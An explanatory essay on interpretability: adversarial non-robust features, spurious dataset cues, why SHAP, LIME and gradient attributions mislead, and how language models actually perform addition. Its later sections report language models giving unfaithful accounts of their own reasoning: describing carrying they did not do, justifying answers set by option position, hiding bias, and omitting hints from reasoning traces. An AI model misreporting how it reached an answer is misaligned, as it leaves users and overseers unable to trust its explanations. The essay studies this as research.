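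They define a feature as a number computed from the image, f(x). The correct label y is +1 for one class and −1 for the other. A feature is useful if y × f(x) is positive on average, meaning that it tends to indicate the correct class. It is robust if the average stays positive after an adversary makes the most damaging small change to each image. A non-robust feature is useful on ordinary images but not after such changes.

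Ilyas and colleagues tested whether non-robust features carry real information. They took training images from ten classes, changed each one imperceptibly until a standard classifier assigned it to a randomly chosen class, and relabelled it with that class. A picture that still looked like a dog might now have the label "cat", so most of the labels looked wrong to a person. They trained a new classifier on these images alone and tested it on ordinary photographs with the correct labels. It was right 63 per cent of the time, compared with 10 per cent for guessing and 95 per cent for a classifier with normal training.

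In a harder version, they gave every image of a class the same wrong label, so that all dogs, for instance, were labelled as horses. If the new classifier relied on what is visible in these pictures, it would get ordinary photographs wrong. It still got 44 per cent right, so it must have relied more on the faint details than on what people can see.

These features therefore predict the labels of new images, at least those from the same collection. It is less clear whether they are useful more widely. In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features* (2023), Ang Li and colleagues found that non-robust features were of little use to models trained by several other methods, such as filling in hidden parts of an image. They suggest that the features work more like shortcuts for one kind of training.

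Medical images also contain patterns that people do not expect. In *AI recognition of patient race in medical imaging* (2022), Judy Gichoya and colleagues trained models to predict patients' self-reported race, which radiologists cannot do from an X-ray. The models scored between 0.91 and 0.99 on chest and other X-rays, including images from hospitals that had supplied no training data. This score is the probability that a model rates a random member of a group as more likely to belong to it than a random person outside it, so guessing would score 0.5.

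Gichoya and colleagues looked for an obvious explanation and found none. Body mass index predicted race with a score of only 0.55, and the pattern of diseases predicted it with a score of 0.61. The models did not depend on any one part of the body. They could still predict race from images filtered so heavily that the human experts could no longer tell they were X-rays.

Models may recognize race in chest x-rays partly because of how hospitals take the images. William Lotter (2024), in *Acquisition parameters influence AI recognition of race in chest x-rays*, found that technical factors in taking and processing an image affected a model's predictions of race. To the extent that models rely on these factors, different equipment or procedures could change the pattern. Lotter's finding does not show that these factors explain all of the models' success, so some of the signal may come from the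 patients' bodies.

A faithful explanation is of little use to a radiologist here. A heat map can mark where the evidence lies, but if the evidence is a faint texture spread over the whole image, the radiologist will just see an ordinary X-ray. Doctors could at least argue about whether the asthma rule was plausible.

### Accidents of the dataset

A pattern can also predict the answer only because of how somebody put the examples together. In *Finding Deceptive Opinion Spam by Any Stretch of the Imagination* (2011), Myle Ott and colleagues collected 400 genuine reviews of 20 hotels from a travel website and paid online workers to write 400 fake ones. A classifier told them apart with nearly 90 per cent accuracy, while three human judges scored between 53 and 62 per cent. All the hotels were in Chicago, and the word "Chicago" was one of the strongest signs of a fake. This puzzled people, and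 a later paper on teaching them to spot fake reviews is titled *"Why is 'Chicago' deceptive?"* (Lai, Liu and Tan, 2020).

The word "Chicago" is clearly an accidental clue, because it would be useless for reviews of hotels in Rome, but it may reflect a more general pattern. Ott and colleagues found that genuine reviews included more about the rooms, such as the size of the bathroom, while fake ones focused on matters outside the hotel. Someone who has never stayed in a hotel knows which city it is in but not what the bathroom is like. If that is the reason, the model has learned a local version of a habit that fake reviewers may have elsewhere. Readers can't tell whether it has from an attribution that marks "Chicago" as important.

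Image collections contain accidental patterns that are less obvious. In *Overinterpretation reveals image classification model pathologies* (2021), Brandon Carter and colleagues looked for the smallest set of pixels that would keep a classifier confident. On a collection of small images, classifiers remained confident when the researchers hid 95 per cent of each picture, leaving about 50 of its 1,024 pixels. People could not tell what the remaining pixels showed. On ImageNet, a much larger collection of photographs, pixels near the border could be enough to keep a classifier confident.

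Carter and colleagues call this overinterpretation, because the classifier finds far more evidence in a few pixels than a person would. Their experiments used unaltered pixels from the original images, unlike the experiments of Ilyas and colleagues. The patterns were valid within each collection, since classifiers trained on such fragments also did well on new images from the same source. Some patterns may also hold outside their collection. For example, a strip of blue at the edge does make an aeroplane more likely than a frog. But we can't tell which patterns do from high accuracy on images from the same collection.

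Clark, Oliveira and colleagues (2026) deliberately created such an accident in *Feature salience* to study it under controlled conditions. They put a translucent watermark on 80 per cent of 4,800 dog pictures and 20 per cent of 4,800 cat pictures. On the measure that Gichoya and colleagues used, classifiers trained on these pictures scored 0.92 on new pictures with the same imbalance, but 0.79 when the watermark appeared equally often on dogs and cats. These classifiers had learned to treat the watermark as a sign of a dog. Classifiers trained with the watermark on half of each group scored about 0.89 in both tests.

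Researchers have used heat maps to check whether a classifier relies on an unexpected pattern, but the maps can be misleading. One well-known paper reported that a classifier recognised horses by a photographer's watermark. When Clark and colleagues applied five attribution methods to their own classifiers, however, all five marked the watermark as important whether or not it had predicted the animal in training, and even when the training images had no watermarks. The heat maps looked much like the output of a simple edge-detection filter, which does not use the classifier at all.

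The highlighting had some basis even for the classifiers trained without watermarks, since their score fell from 0.90 to 0.87 when half the test pictures had one. But a user could not have learned from the highlighting which classifiers used the watermark to identify dogs, which was revealed by the change in their scores on the rebalanced pictures.

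## What gets lost when a non-linear model is summarised feature by feature?

A correct feature attribution can still mislead its reader about the model, because a single number cannot describe an effect that depends on other inputs or changes direction.

### Two drugs

Suppose a model scores a patient's risk of a bad reaction based on which of two drugs the patient takes. The table gives the scores for two versions of the model.

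| | No drug | A alone | B alone | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Harmful only together** | 10 | 10 | 10 | 50 |
| **Harmful only alone** | 10 | 40 | 40 | 10 |

A doctor has a patient on two drugs and wants to know how much each contributes to a model's score. SHAP, one of the most widely used attribution methods, calculates this using the Shapley value, a way to divide a team's earnings among its members that comes from game theory. Lundberg and Lee (2017) introduced SHAP in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* and proved that, within a class of additive attributions, only one solution has a certain set of desirable properties.

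A drug's Shapley value is the average change in the score when that drug is added, taken over every order in which the drugs can be added to a baseline, here a patient on no drugs. When drugs A and B are harmful only together, adding A first leaves the score at 10, while adding A after B raises it from 10 to 50. A's value is the average of 0 and 40, which is 20. B's value is also 20, and the two add up to 40, the difference between the patient's score and the baseline.

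The general formula, for any number of inputs, is

value of input j = Σ [ |S|! × (d − |S| − 1)! / d! ] × [ v(S and j) − v(S) ]

Here d is the number of inputs, S is a set of inputs that excludes j, and v(S) is the model's output when the inputs in S have the patient's values and the rest stay at the baseline. The sum runs over every such set. The fraction is the share of orders in which exactly the inputs in S come before j, and when there are only two inputs it is always one half.

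If the patient stopped taking drug A, the model's score would fall from 50 to 10, but a doctor who sees 20 next to the drug would probably expect it to fall only to 30. If each drug is harmful only when taken without the other, adding A raises the score by 30 when A comes first and lowers it by 30 when A comes after B. The changes cancel out, so both drugs get a value of 0 and look irrelevant, even though stopping either one would raise the score from 10 to 40.

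The values are correct, since 20 and 0 are the average changes, but the doctor misreads an average as the effect of stopping the drug. The summary has also lost information, because even a more careful doctor could not tell from the values alone which model produced them. Four scores of 10, 30, 30 and 50 would also give values of 20 and 20, and in that model stopping A would leave 30. A score of 10 for everyone would also give values of 0 and 0, and with that model neither drug would matter.

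*Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures* (2020) argues that the game-theoretic problem Shapley values solve does not match the uses people propose for them. It advises against using them except in narrow settings where they have a clear interpretation.

### Slopes and straight-line fits

*Why Should I Trust You?* (2016) introduced LIME, which makes altered copies of the input, runs the model on them and fits a linear formula to the results, usually counting the copies closest to the input most heavily. Each feature's weight in the formula is its attribution.

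With two drugs there are only four cases to fit. When the drugs are harmful only together and all four cases count equally, the best formula is 20 points for A plus 20 points for B. It gives 0, 20, 20 and 40 where the model gives 10, 10, 10 and 50, so it is wrong by 10 points every time. If each change of drug instead cuts a case's weight to a quarter, the number for A rises to 32, and it approaches 40, the true effect of stopping A, as the more distant cases lose influence. When the drugs are harmful only alone, the same reweighting moves the number for A from 0 to −18. The choice of neighbourhood therefore affects the answer, but readers can't tell from the answer which neighbourhood was used. *Why Should You Trust My Explanation?* (2019) warns that LIME explanations have several sources of uncertainty that users should not overlook.

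A gradient is simpler still. It is the slope of the output at the person's current values, or how fast the output changes as one input moves slightly and the others stay fixed. Suppose a model scores athletes' fitness from x, their weekly hours of hard training:

score = x × (10 − x)

An athlete who trains for 2 hours scores 16, and so does one who trains for 8. The slope of the score is 10 − 2x, where x is hours of training, so it is +6 for the first athlete and −6 for the second. The explanation for the first athlete is that more training would help, and for the second that it would hurt. Both explanations are correct, but if the athletes compared them, they might well decide that the model was inconsistent.

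At 5 hours the slope is 0, even though the score depends only on training and is at its maximum of 25. A slope is also accurate only for small changes. At a slope of +6, six more hours would raise the first athlete's score from 16 to 52, but the model would give 16 again.

These two athletes get the same Shapley value, because with a single input the value is the person's score minus the baseline. In practice the baseline is usually an average over a dataset, so the value also depends on other people. *Explanation Design in Strategic Learning* (2025) describes a model that subtracts the square of an input from the score. For a person whose input is 4, the slope is −8, so raising the input lowers the score. If other people's inputs are spread evenly between 2 and 5, their squares average 13 and this person's Shapley value is 13 − 16 = −3. If they are spread evenly between 2 and 8, the squares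 average 28 and the value is +12. The sign changes even though the person and the model stay the same, so the person cannot use it to decide which way to change the input.

### When methods disagree

The athlete who trains for 8 hours could receive four explanations. The gradient is −6. Gradient × Input multiplies this by the 8 hours and gives −48. Integrated Gradients averages the slope along a straight path from a baseline and multiplies it by the distance. If the baseline is no training, Integrated Gradients and SHAP both give +16. Training counts against the athlete in the first two explanations and in the athlete's favour in the other two. None of them is an error, because the slope at 8 hours is negative even though 8 hours scores higher than none.

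For *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning* (2022), Krishna, Han and colleagues interviewed 25 data scientists who used attribution methods at work, and 21 had often seen explanations of the same prediction disagree. One had seen a bankruptcy count towards a loan denial in one explanation and against it in another.

Krishna and colleagues then compared six explanation methods on four datasets. For a neural network that sorted criminal defendants by risk of reoffending, 10 of the 15 pairs of methods had negative rank correlations for several defendants, meaning that inputs one method ranked near the top tended to be ranked near the bottom by the other. Disagreement was at least as strong for neural networks as for logistic regression. It was stronger still for text, where every word is an input. But on photographs, LIME and a version of SHAP had a rank correlation of 0.90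 when both scored the same large patches.

Krishna and colleagues showed practitioners and researchers pairs of conflicting explanations and asked which they would rely on. In 86 per cent of the responses, people either used an arbitrary rule, such as picking a favourite method, or did not know how to choose.

*GRANITE* (2026) traces the conflicts to differences in how methods treat interactions and correlated inputs. It divides the data into regions where these differences matter little, and the methods then agree much better. The two-drug example shows why this can work. When the drugs are harmful only together, drug A's effect varies across patients, but among those who take B it is always 40, and both SHAP and LIME would find it.

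Correlated inputs raise a separate problem. Suppose doctors nearly always prescribe drugs A and B together. The usual, "interventional" version of SHAP uses the model's score for a patient taking only A, which may be meaningless because the training data contain few such patients. A "conditional" version uses the model's expected score for patients who take A, most of whom also take B, so it can give A a large value even if the model ignores A. According to *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026), the two versions agree only when the inputs are independent, and anyone who publishes Shapley values should name the version they used.

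The same paper describes the interventional value as how the prediction would change if someone forced an input to its baseline, which is also how the doctor read it. But when the drugs are harmful only together, forcing A to its baseline changes the score by 40, while A's Shapley value is 20.

Even a single explanation method can give conflicting answers after a model is retrained. If two inputs carry almost the same information, a model can rely mainly on either one with equal accuracy. *The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) proves that under these conditions no ranking of inputs can be faithful, stable and complete at once. Switching to conditional values does not help if the two inputs have equal effects. A lender could retrain its model on the same kind of data, see no change in accuracy, and have to give an applicant a different main reason for the same decision.

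### An impossibility theorem

Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022), in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, proved that such problems extend beyond a few awkward examples. They imagine a user who sees an input's attribution and has to decide how the model behaves near the input's current value, for instance whether raising the input would raise or lower the output. The user may follow any rule for turning the attribution into a decision. A rule's score is its lowest success rate on any model where raising the input raises the output, plus its lowest success rate on any model where raising the input lowers the output. A coin toss scores 0.5 + 0.5 = 1. For a whole family of attribution methods, they proved that no rule can score more than 1.

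SHAP and Integrated Gradients belong to the family of attribution methods that are complete and linear. A complete method's attributions add up to the difference between the model's output and its average output over the baseline. In a linear method, when the model is additive, each input gets the attribution it would get if its own term were the whole model.

The fitness score illustrates the proof. The athlete who trains for 2 hours scores 16, and SHAP's attribution is 16 minus the average score of the athletes in the baseline. Someone could leave the curve unchanged around 2 hours, where it rises, and bend it elsewhere until the average was 6, 16 or 26. The attribution would then be 10, 0 or −10. The same could be done with a curve that falls at 2 hours, so any attribution is possible whether a little more training would raise or lower the athlete's score.

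The theorem requires a baseline that includes cases outside the range the user is asking about, though a single distant training example is enough. The set of possible models must also include ones that can bend in this way, such as neural networks, so the theorem doesn't apply to a set of only linear models. The result concerns the worst case, so a rule fails if it breaks down on some possible models, even if it works on most models people actually train.

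Bilodeau and colleagues therefore looked at average performance too. For a simple family of curves with one coefficient drawn at random, they proved that the attribution and the slope have opposite signs between 25 and 50 per cent of the time. They also trained neural networks on eight standard datasets and tested whether attributions could show which direction to change an input to raise the output, and which inputs the output was sensitive to. SHAP and Integrated Gradients performed close to chance in almost every test. Gradients and LIME did much better on some of the tabular datasets, but no method did much better than chance on images, where every pixel counted as an input.

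These failures matter because people do take a near-zero attribution to mean that a feature has no effect. Bilodeau and colleagues cite a study of clinical trials in which researchers interpreted Shapley values near zero this way, concluding that an eligibility rule had no effect on patients' survival. But the drugs that are harmful only when taken alone also have Shapley values of zero.

A more direct way to find out what happens when an input changes is to change it and run the model again. The doctor needs only one more run to learn that stopping A would leave a score of 10. Larger questions take more runs. Bilodeau and colleagues calculate that about 20,000 would be enough to check whether a model responds to a ten-pixel watermark, with no false alarms and a detection rate above 90 per cent, if the model's output cannot change too abruptly.

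*Sum-of-Parts* (2023) proves a different impossibility result, for much simpler functions with only one group of correlated inputs. It avoids the problem by attributing the output to groups of inputs, so a doctor would see 40 points next to the pair of drugs.

### How readers misread attributions

People who work with these methods often do not know what the scores mean. In *Interpreting Interpretability*, Kaur, Nori and colleagues surveyed 197 data scientists, who saw charts made either with SHAP or from an additive model. Only 5.6 per cent correctly described what the score axis measured on charts for single predictions, and another 16.4 per cent were partly right. More than half did not understand the axis at all, often thinking it showed the model's predictions. Those who saw charts from the additive model answered questions about them more accurately than those who saw SHAP charts.

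Kaur and colleagues rearranged the names of the inputs for about half the participants, so that the names of the least important ones appeared at the top. These people had less confidence in the model, but they rated it as no less ready for use, and few said anything looked suspicious. In a smaller study, they replaced the ages of some high earners with 38, which produced a spike in the chart at that age. Only 4 of 11 data scientists noticed a problem. One remarked, "Not sure why, but the explanation clearly shows it... makes sense."

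So misreading can make people too trusting as well as too doubtful. Kaur and colleagues tested experienced professionals on unfamiliar charts, but people also misread very simple displays. In *Human Interpretation of Saliency-based Explanation Over Text*, Schuff, Jacovi and colleagues (2022) showed 50 online workers 150 short reviews in which a deeper red supposedly marked the words that mattered more to a model. The workers rated how important one word in each review had been to the model, on a scale from 1 to 7. The colours were random, so nothing about a word except its colour should have affected the rating.

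Colour had by far the largest effect on ratings, but they also rose with the length of the word up to about eight letters, probably because longer words produce a larger coloured area. Words in short sentences got higher ratings, as did words that express strong feelings. One participant gave a red full stop only 3 out of 7 because they could not see why a full stop would matter. They had read the explanation, disagreed with it and compromised on the rating, although the question was only about what mattered to the model.

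Schuff and colleagues found the effect of word length again with German sentences and with colours from Integrated Gradients. *Neighboring Words Affect Human Interpretation of Saliency Explanations* (2023) reproduced it with SHAP values on Wikipedia texts. The evidence for an effect of emotional words is weaker, because that effect did not reappear with Integrated Gradients. Replacing the colours with bar charts removed the effect of word length. A better display can presumably do less to counter readers' own opinions about which words should count.

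In their work on highlighted text, Jacovi and Goldberg suggest why readers add so much to an explanation. People explain one another's behaviour by intentions as well as causes, as in "she drank the water because she was thirsty", and they do the same with machines. When they see a highlighted passage, they imagine that somebody chose it for a purpose. They may take it for a summary containing everything needed to decide, or for evidence picked out afterwards to support a decision. These readings imply different things about the words that are not highlighted, and the highlighting method may guarantee neither.

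Their example is a film review that reads, "Interesting movie about the history of Iran, only disappointed that it's so short." Suppose the selector in one of their two-part classifiers has learned that "Iran" tends to appear in negative reviews, but it highlights words as people would. Because people would not give "Iran" as a reason, it highlights "disappointed" instead. The predictor sees only that word and wrongly classifies the review as negative. The highlight is faithful, but a reader would conclude from it that the system had made an innocent mistake about "disappointed", even though changing "Iran" to "Hawaii" would reverse the result.

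Jacovi and Goldberg conclude that designers should first work out what readers will take a highlight to mean, then build a system that makes that interpretation true. They propose classifying the full text first, then choosing words that lead the same classifier to the same answer. The highlight is then evidence for the decision and need not fully explain it. By the same reasoning, anyone who shows the doctor a 20 next to drug A should expect the doctor to subtract it.

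### When attributions are reliable

*Towards Rigorous Explainability by Feature Attribution* (2026) takes the criticism furthest. It cites many cases of misleading SHAP scores and argues that researchers should reassess the most significant conclusions in the many publications that rely on SHAP. That seems right for conclusions that treat a Shapley value as the effect of changing an input in a model with strong interactions. Attributions can still be useful, though, because many users want to know something else. In the experiments that introduced LIME, people without expertise used its explanations to pick which of two classifiers would work better in the real world. For that, they mainly needed to see which words a classifier relied on, not what would happen if a word changed.

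A feature-by-feature summary of an additive model loses nothing. Each Shapley value depends only on its own input, and changing that input changes the value by exactly as much as it changes the model's output. If the four drug scores were 10, 30, 30 and 50, the doctor's subtraction would be correct.

Recent work extends this to models that are simple enough without being additive. *When Are Local Post-hoc Explanations Informative?* (Günther, Szabados and colleagues, 2025) defines an explanation as informative if it lets the reader rule out some of the ways the model might behave on other inputs. The paper proves that gradients are uninformative if the model could be any smooth function, and that SHAP is uninformative if it could be any decision tree, a model that sorts cases by a series of yes-or-no questions. Both become informative when the reader knows that the model is simple, which for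 gradients means that its slopes are small and change slowly, and for SHAP means that the tree has few questions.

The fitness score shows what this extra knowledge adds. The slope at 2 hours is +6, but if the curve could have any smooth shape, the score at 3 hours could be anything. If the athlete also knows that the slope never changes by more than 2 per hour, an extra hour must add between 5 and 7 points. (It adds 5.)

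Users rarely know how simple a model is, so whoever supplies the explanation would have to tell them. *We Need Explanation Cards to Connect Explanation Algorithms to the Real World* (Günther, Szabados and colleagues, 2026) shows how they could do this for a model that predicts heart disease. The researchers plotted the SHAP values for age for one patient and the 50 most similar patients, and the values rose with age. A doctor would conclude that the patient's predicted risk would be higher if the patient were older. But when the researchers raised the patient's age in the model and kept everything else fixed, the predicted risk fell. Raising the age can also change the SHAP values of other inputs, such as chest pain during exercise, which a chart for age does not show.

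Their proposed card adds a check. For every patient in the group, the supplier varies the age, reruns the model and plots the largest and smallest changes in the prediction as a band around the SHAP values. A narrow band means the model is close to additive for patients like these, so the doctor can read the chart as the effect of age. The band was wide for this patient, so the doctor would know not to read the chart that way.

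A large attribution may also be better evidence that a feature matters than a small one is that it doesn't. *Evaluating the Causal Faithfulness of SHAP as a Candidate Attribution Method* (2026) applied SHAP to features extracted from inside a language model and compared the attributions with the effects of intervening on the model. The results suggested this asymmetry in one model on one task. The likely reason is that a deletion spreads its effects over many features, each of which changes too little to detect.

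## Why does the actual working of a language model look strange?

An attribution gives each input a number, but it does not show how the model calculates its output from those inputs. Researchers have tried to follow that calculation inside language models, and they often choose arithmetic because everyone knows how people do it. These models learned to add while learning to predict text, without anyone programming them to do so. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, writes in *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* that the strategies a model learns "arrive inscrutable to us, the model's developers".

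A language model splits text into tokens, which may be words, parts of words or numbers, and represents each as a long list of values. Dozens of layers then update these lists. In each layer, attention heads copy information from one token's list to another's, and units called neurons compute new values from it. At the end, the model scores every possible next token, and a higher score makes a token more likely to come next.

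### Adding 36 and 59

Someone who adds 36 and 59 on paper adds 6 and 9 to get 15, writes down the 5, carries the 1, and adds 3, 5 and 1 to get 9. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee et al., 2025) traces how Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small model Anthropic released in October 2024, arrives at the same answer, 95.

Single neurons are hard to interpret because many respond to several unrelated things. The researchers therefore built a replacement model that imitates the original with 30 million "features". Only a few are active at once, and many stand for something a person can name. For a given prompt, the researchers could then graph which features activated which others.

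In the graph for this sum, one path estimates the size of the answer. Features for a number near 36 and a number near 60 activate a feature for a sum near 92. A second path, running in parallel, handles only the last digit. Features for a number ending in 6 and a number ending in 9 activate a feature for a sum ending in 5, much as a person remembers that 6 and 9 make 15. The model then combines the two results. The number ending in 5 that is closest to 92 is 95, so that is the answer. The estimate can be off by up to 4 and still give the right answer, and the model never needs to carry a 1.

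The researchers tested the graph by changing features in the original model. When they suppressed the features for a number ending in 6, the model answered 98, which has the correct tens digit but the wrong last digit. When they suppressed the features for a number ending in 9, it answered 91. The two paths are therefore at least partly separate, although nobody has a neat explanation for why the model gave those particular wrong digits.

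The feature that combines a 6 and a 9 is also active in text that contains no sum. For example, it is active when the model has to predict the year in a citation of volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*. A volume's year is 1959 plus its number, and 1959 + 36 = 1995. When the researchers replaced this feature with one for two numbers that both end in 9, the predicted year changed from 1995 to 1998.

Lindsey and colleagues also asked the model how it had added 36 and 59. It replied that it had added the ones to get 15, "carried the 1" and added the tens. The graph for this longer conversation contained the same features as before, and the model had not carried anything. They think the two differ because a model learns to explain addition by imitating explanations in its training text, but learns to add by a separate process.

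Selbst and Barocas would call the traced method unintuitive, since few people would have guessed it but anyone can follow it. The model's own account is convincing but falsely describes how the model reached its answer. Someone who believed it would still predict the model's answers to other sums very well, because carrying and the traced method both give the right total.

The tracing is incomplete. Lindsey and colleagues say that their graphs give satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and that even the successful graphs capture only a small fraction of what the model does. The replacement model does not match the original exactly, so each graph includes error terms that nobody can interpret. The graphs also take the behaviour of the attention heads as given rather than explaining it.

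### Numbers on a helix

One might expect a model to store a number as a quantity, like a point on a ruler. Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025), in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, studied three openly available models, GPT-J, Pythia-6.9B and Llama 3.1 8B, and found that they represent numbers with a line and several circles. On a circle with a period of 10, the numbers 6, 16, 26 and 36 all share one point. Other circles repeat every 2, 5 and 100 numbers. A line and a circle together make a helix, like a spiral staircase on which every tenth step is directly above the last. In the formula, the model's internal values for a number *a* are a weighted mixture of

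a, cos(2πa / T) and sin(2πa / T), for T = 2, 5, 10 and 100

When numbers are represented as points on a circle, adding two numbers amounts to adding two angles. On a circle with a period of 10, each unit is a turn of 36 degrees, so 36 sits at 216 degrees and 59 at 324. These add up to 540 degrees, a full turn plus 180, which is the point for 5. On a circle with a period of 100, each unit is 3.6 degrees, so the angles are 129.6 and 212.4. They add up to 342, the point for 95. The period-100 circle would be enough if the model could read it exactly. If the model can only read it roughly, the period-10 circle gives the last digit, which resembles how the work is divided in Claude.

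In GPT-J, which has 28 layers, a few attention heads, mostly in layers 9 to 14, copy the two helices to the position of the equals sign. Layers 14 to 18 build the helix for the sum, and later layers turn it into a score for the answer.

To test whether GPT-J uses the helix, Kantamneni and Tegmark gave it a sum with the wrong first number, then replaced the internal values for that number with values for the right one. Inserting values recorded from the model itself raised the score for the right answer by 8.3 points. Values calculated from the helix formula raised it by 7.2, and values from a polynomial curve with about as many terms raised it by only 3.1. The helix therefore preserves most of the information about a number that the model uses for addition. For some other tasks, such as multiplying by 1.5, a general statistical summary of the same size did better, so the model's representation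 of numbers probably has further structure that the helix misses.

The account is weaker on how the model adds. The researchers replaced the values of important neurons with formulas based on the helix and recovered about 75 per cent of the original performance. They saw the helices for the two numbers go in and the helix for the sum come out, but could not isolate the rotation itself. They suspect the model uses a rule from trigonometry, cos(a + b) = cos a cos b − sin a sin b.

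### Many small rules

Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024) had already reached a different conclusion in *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, which examined GPT-J, Pythia-6.9B and two Llama models. They found that the models add by combining simple rules, each followed by individual neurons, rather than by using a single method. They call this a "bag of heuristics". For 226 − 68, one neuron responds because the answer lies between 150 and 180, and others may respond because the first number is even or falls within a certain range. Each rule slightly raises the scores of some answers, and 158 gets the highest score because enough rules raise it.

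The researchers first looked for the parts of Llama 3 8B that matter for arithmetic by replacing the values in one part at a time with values from another problem. The parts they kept accounted for 96 per cent of the model's performance on problems it could already solve. Within those parts, about 200 neurons per layer were enough, and they could match 91 per cent of these neurons to at least one simple rule.

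They then switched off all the neurons for one rule at a time. Accuracy, which started at 95 per cent, fell by an average of 29 percentage points on problems that fit the rule and by less on other problems. The model still solved many of the problems that fit the rule because each problem draws on several rules, and because some neurons fail to respond to problems that fit their rule.

This account does not fully explain the model's mistakes. The problems it got wrong had more matching rules than the ones it got right, so a lack of matching rules does not explain the errors. However, the rules gave the right answer slightly less support in those cases. Nikankin and colleagues also acknowledge that they chose the types of rule themselves, by looking for patterns that people can recognise.

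The two accounts may conflict less than they seem to. A neuron that responds whenever a sum ends in 5 follows a small rule and also picks out one point on a circle with a period of 10. In *Arithmetic in the Wild* (2026), Feucht, Haklay and colleagues found a group of 28 neurons in one layer of Llama 3.1 8B that fits both descriptions. The neurons form clusters, each of which computes the sum for a different period.

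These neurons also work out dates. When asked "what month is six months after August?", Llama adds 6 and 8 to get 14 and then converts 14 to February. Feucht and colleagues showed this by copying the relevant internal values from the question about August into an unrelated addition problem. In more than 60 per cent of such transfers, the model answered with the expected sum, here 14, or with 100 more than it, and it never answered with a month. Copying values the other way, from 6 + 8 into a question about months, made the model answer February. Because Llama represents the months in a circle, the incorrect explanation that it moves six places round the circle would have convinced many researchers.

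### The missing carry

Schoolbook addition works on separate digits, carrying from one column to the next. The models in these studies read a number such as 36 as a single token, so they have no columns to carry between. Nikankin and colleagues warn that models that read one digit at a time might work differently.

Some models keep track of carries. *The Shape of Addition* (2026) reports that when a model adds several numbers, its internal states group by the digit it is about to write, and within each group by the carry from the previous column. But information can be present in a model without affecting the answer. In *How Post-Training Influences Verbalized Algorithmic Computation in Language Models*, Dalton (2026) could read carries from the internal values of Olmo 3, an open model with 7 billion parameters, and then tried to change them. Dalton chose pairs of problems in which switching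 a carry between 0 and 1 should change exactly one digit of the answer. In 64 such pairs, one method of changing the carry produced the predicted answer 12.5 per cent of the time in the fully trained model, and another never did.

Carrying is the step in addition that people would mention first, and it remains the least understood. According to Dalton, no published account of addition in language models identifies a mechanism that researchers can alter so that the digits change and the carry updates correctly. The model may spread the carry over many places, or Dalton may have changed the wrong places.

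Models may also use heuristics alongside exact calculation. *Language Models Compare Quantities Using Number-specific and Unit-specific Heuristics* (2026) found that a combination of heuristics described models' behaviour better than the alternatives it tested, but it did not rule out that the models also calculate the comparison exactly.

### Reasons given after the answer

Most users never see a graph of features. They see the reasons a model writes, and training biases those reasons towards what people find plausible. A model first learns from trillions of tokens of human writing, in which people who explain how they added two numbers usually describe carrying, so the model is likely to describe carrying too.

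Many models then go through reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people judge the model's replies and training makes the preferred kind more likely. Suppose one reply says that the model carried a 1, and another says that it estimated 92 and determined that the answer ended in 5. Only the second is true, but the judges cannot see inside the model, so they cannot reward it for that. If they find the carrying reply clearer, training favours it. Agarwal, Tanneru and Lakkaraju (2024), in *Faithfulness vs. Plausibility*, argue that this training effectively optimises for plausibility and may work against faithfulness. They base this on how training works and did not measure the effect.

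One language model was asked whether the sentence "David Silva took a throw in" was plausible, with "plausible" as option B. It chose B and wrote that throw-ins are common in football. When the options were swapped, it chose B again, which now meant "implausible", and wrote that midfielders like Silva do not usually take throw-ins. Each reason sounds sensible by itself, but the position of the option appears to have decided the answer.

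*Walk the Talk?* (Matton, 2025) looked for such gaps more systematically. Matton used another language model to change one concept at a time in the questions, such as a person's sex or a symptom, and a statistical model to estimate how much each concept affected the answers. These effects were then compared with the concepts the explanations presented as important. Some explanations hid the influence of social bias, and some were misleading about which evidence had affected medical answers.

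Mayne and colleagues, however, found that models' explanations help an observer predict their answers to related questions. Since any sensible reasons might help, whichever model they came from, the researchers also tested explanations from other models that had given the same answer. The model's own explanations were more useful, even when the other model was stronger. If only plausibility mattered, the stronger model's explanations should have helped at least as much, so the explanations probably contain some information about the model that wrote them.

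Mayne and colleagues also criticise earlier tests for relying on tricks or reasoning errors. Better models fall for fewer tricks and make fewer errors, so those tests become less informative as models improve. The new test still found many failures, but they were not mainly about protected characteristics. In questions about income, explanations were about 1.4 times as likely to be highly misleading when the two people differed in education as when they did not. Differences in sex, race or age had almost no such effect. The models seemed to have trouble describing how they used the most relevant facts, which is a more ordinary failing than concealing a bias.

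These findings are compatible with Matton's. An explanation can be informative on average and still leave out an influence in particular cases. One striking example cannot show how often that happens. More plausible explanations are also not always less faithful. In *Towards Faithful Natural Language Explanations* (2024), models whose explanations scored higher for plausibility also tended to score higher for faithfulness, though the sample was small and another language model judged the plausibility.

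Sometimes a plausible explanation is also what the user needs. Agarwal and colleagues give the example of a student who asks what 5! is. The model may have memorised the answer, but the student wants to see 5 × 4 × 3 × 2 × 1 = 120. A doctor deciding whether to follow a model's diagnosis, however, needs to know what the diagnosis was based on.

### Reasoning written before the answer

Reasoning models write a long text, often called a reasoning trace or chain of thought, before they answer. The model reads this trace while producing the answer, so a written "carry the 1" may be part of the calculation. Claude, by contrast, described carrying after it had given its answer, so the description could not have affected the sum.

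Dalton tested this on three versions of Olmo 3, saved after successive stages of training. The earliest had learned from example answers, the next had also learned from a judge model's preferences, and the last had also received rewards for answers that a program could check. Writing out its reasoning clearly improved accuracy at addition only for the last version, by 6.2 percentage points. Dalton then gave each version the reasoning text written by the others. All three did best with text from the last version, so training with checked answers had made the text itself more useful.

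Dalton also blocked the model from attending to particular statements in its own reasoning. In the last version, blocking statements about carries disrupted what followed more than blocking comparable random passages did. The version trained on preferences was about as sensitive to such statements but had no comparable gain in accuracy. This fits the concern about preference training, although the preferences came from a model and the study covered only addition.

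The carry that Dalton could not control inside the model does matter once the model has written it down. But the trace as a whole may still be unfaithful, because it can omit other steps that decide the answer. In experiments that Dalton cites, a hint in the question changed a model's answer, but the model's reasoning did not mention the hint. Later work found the same in reasoning models.

### What readers make of the text

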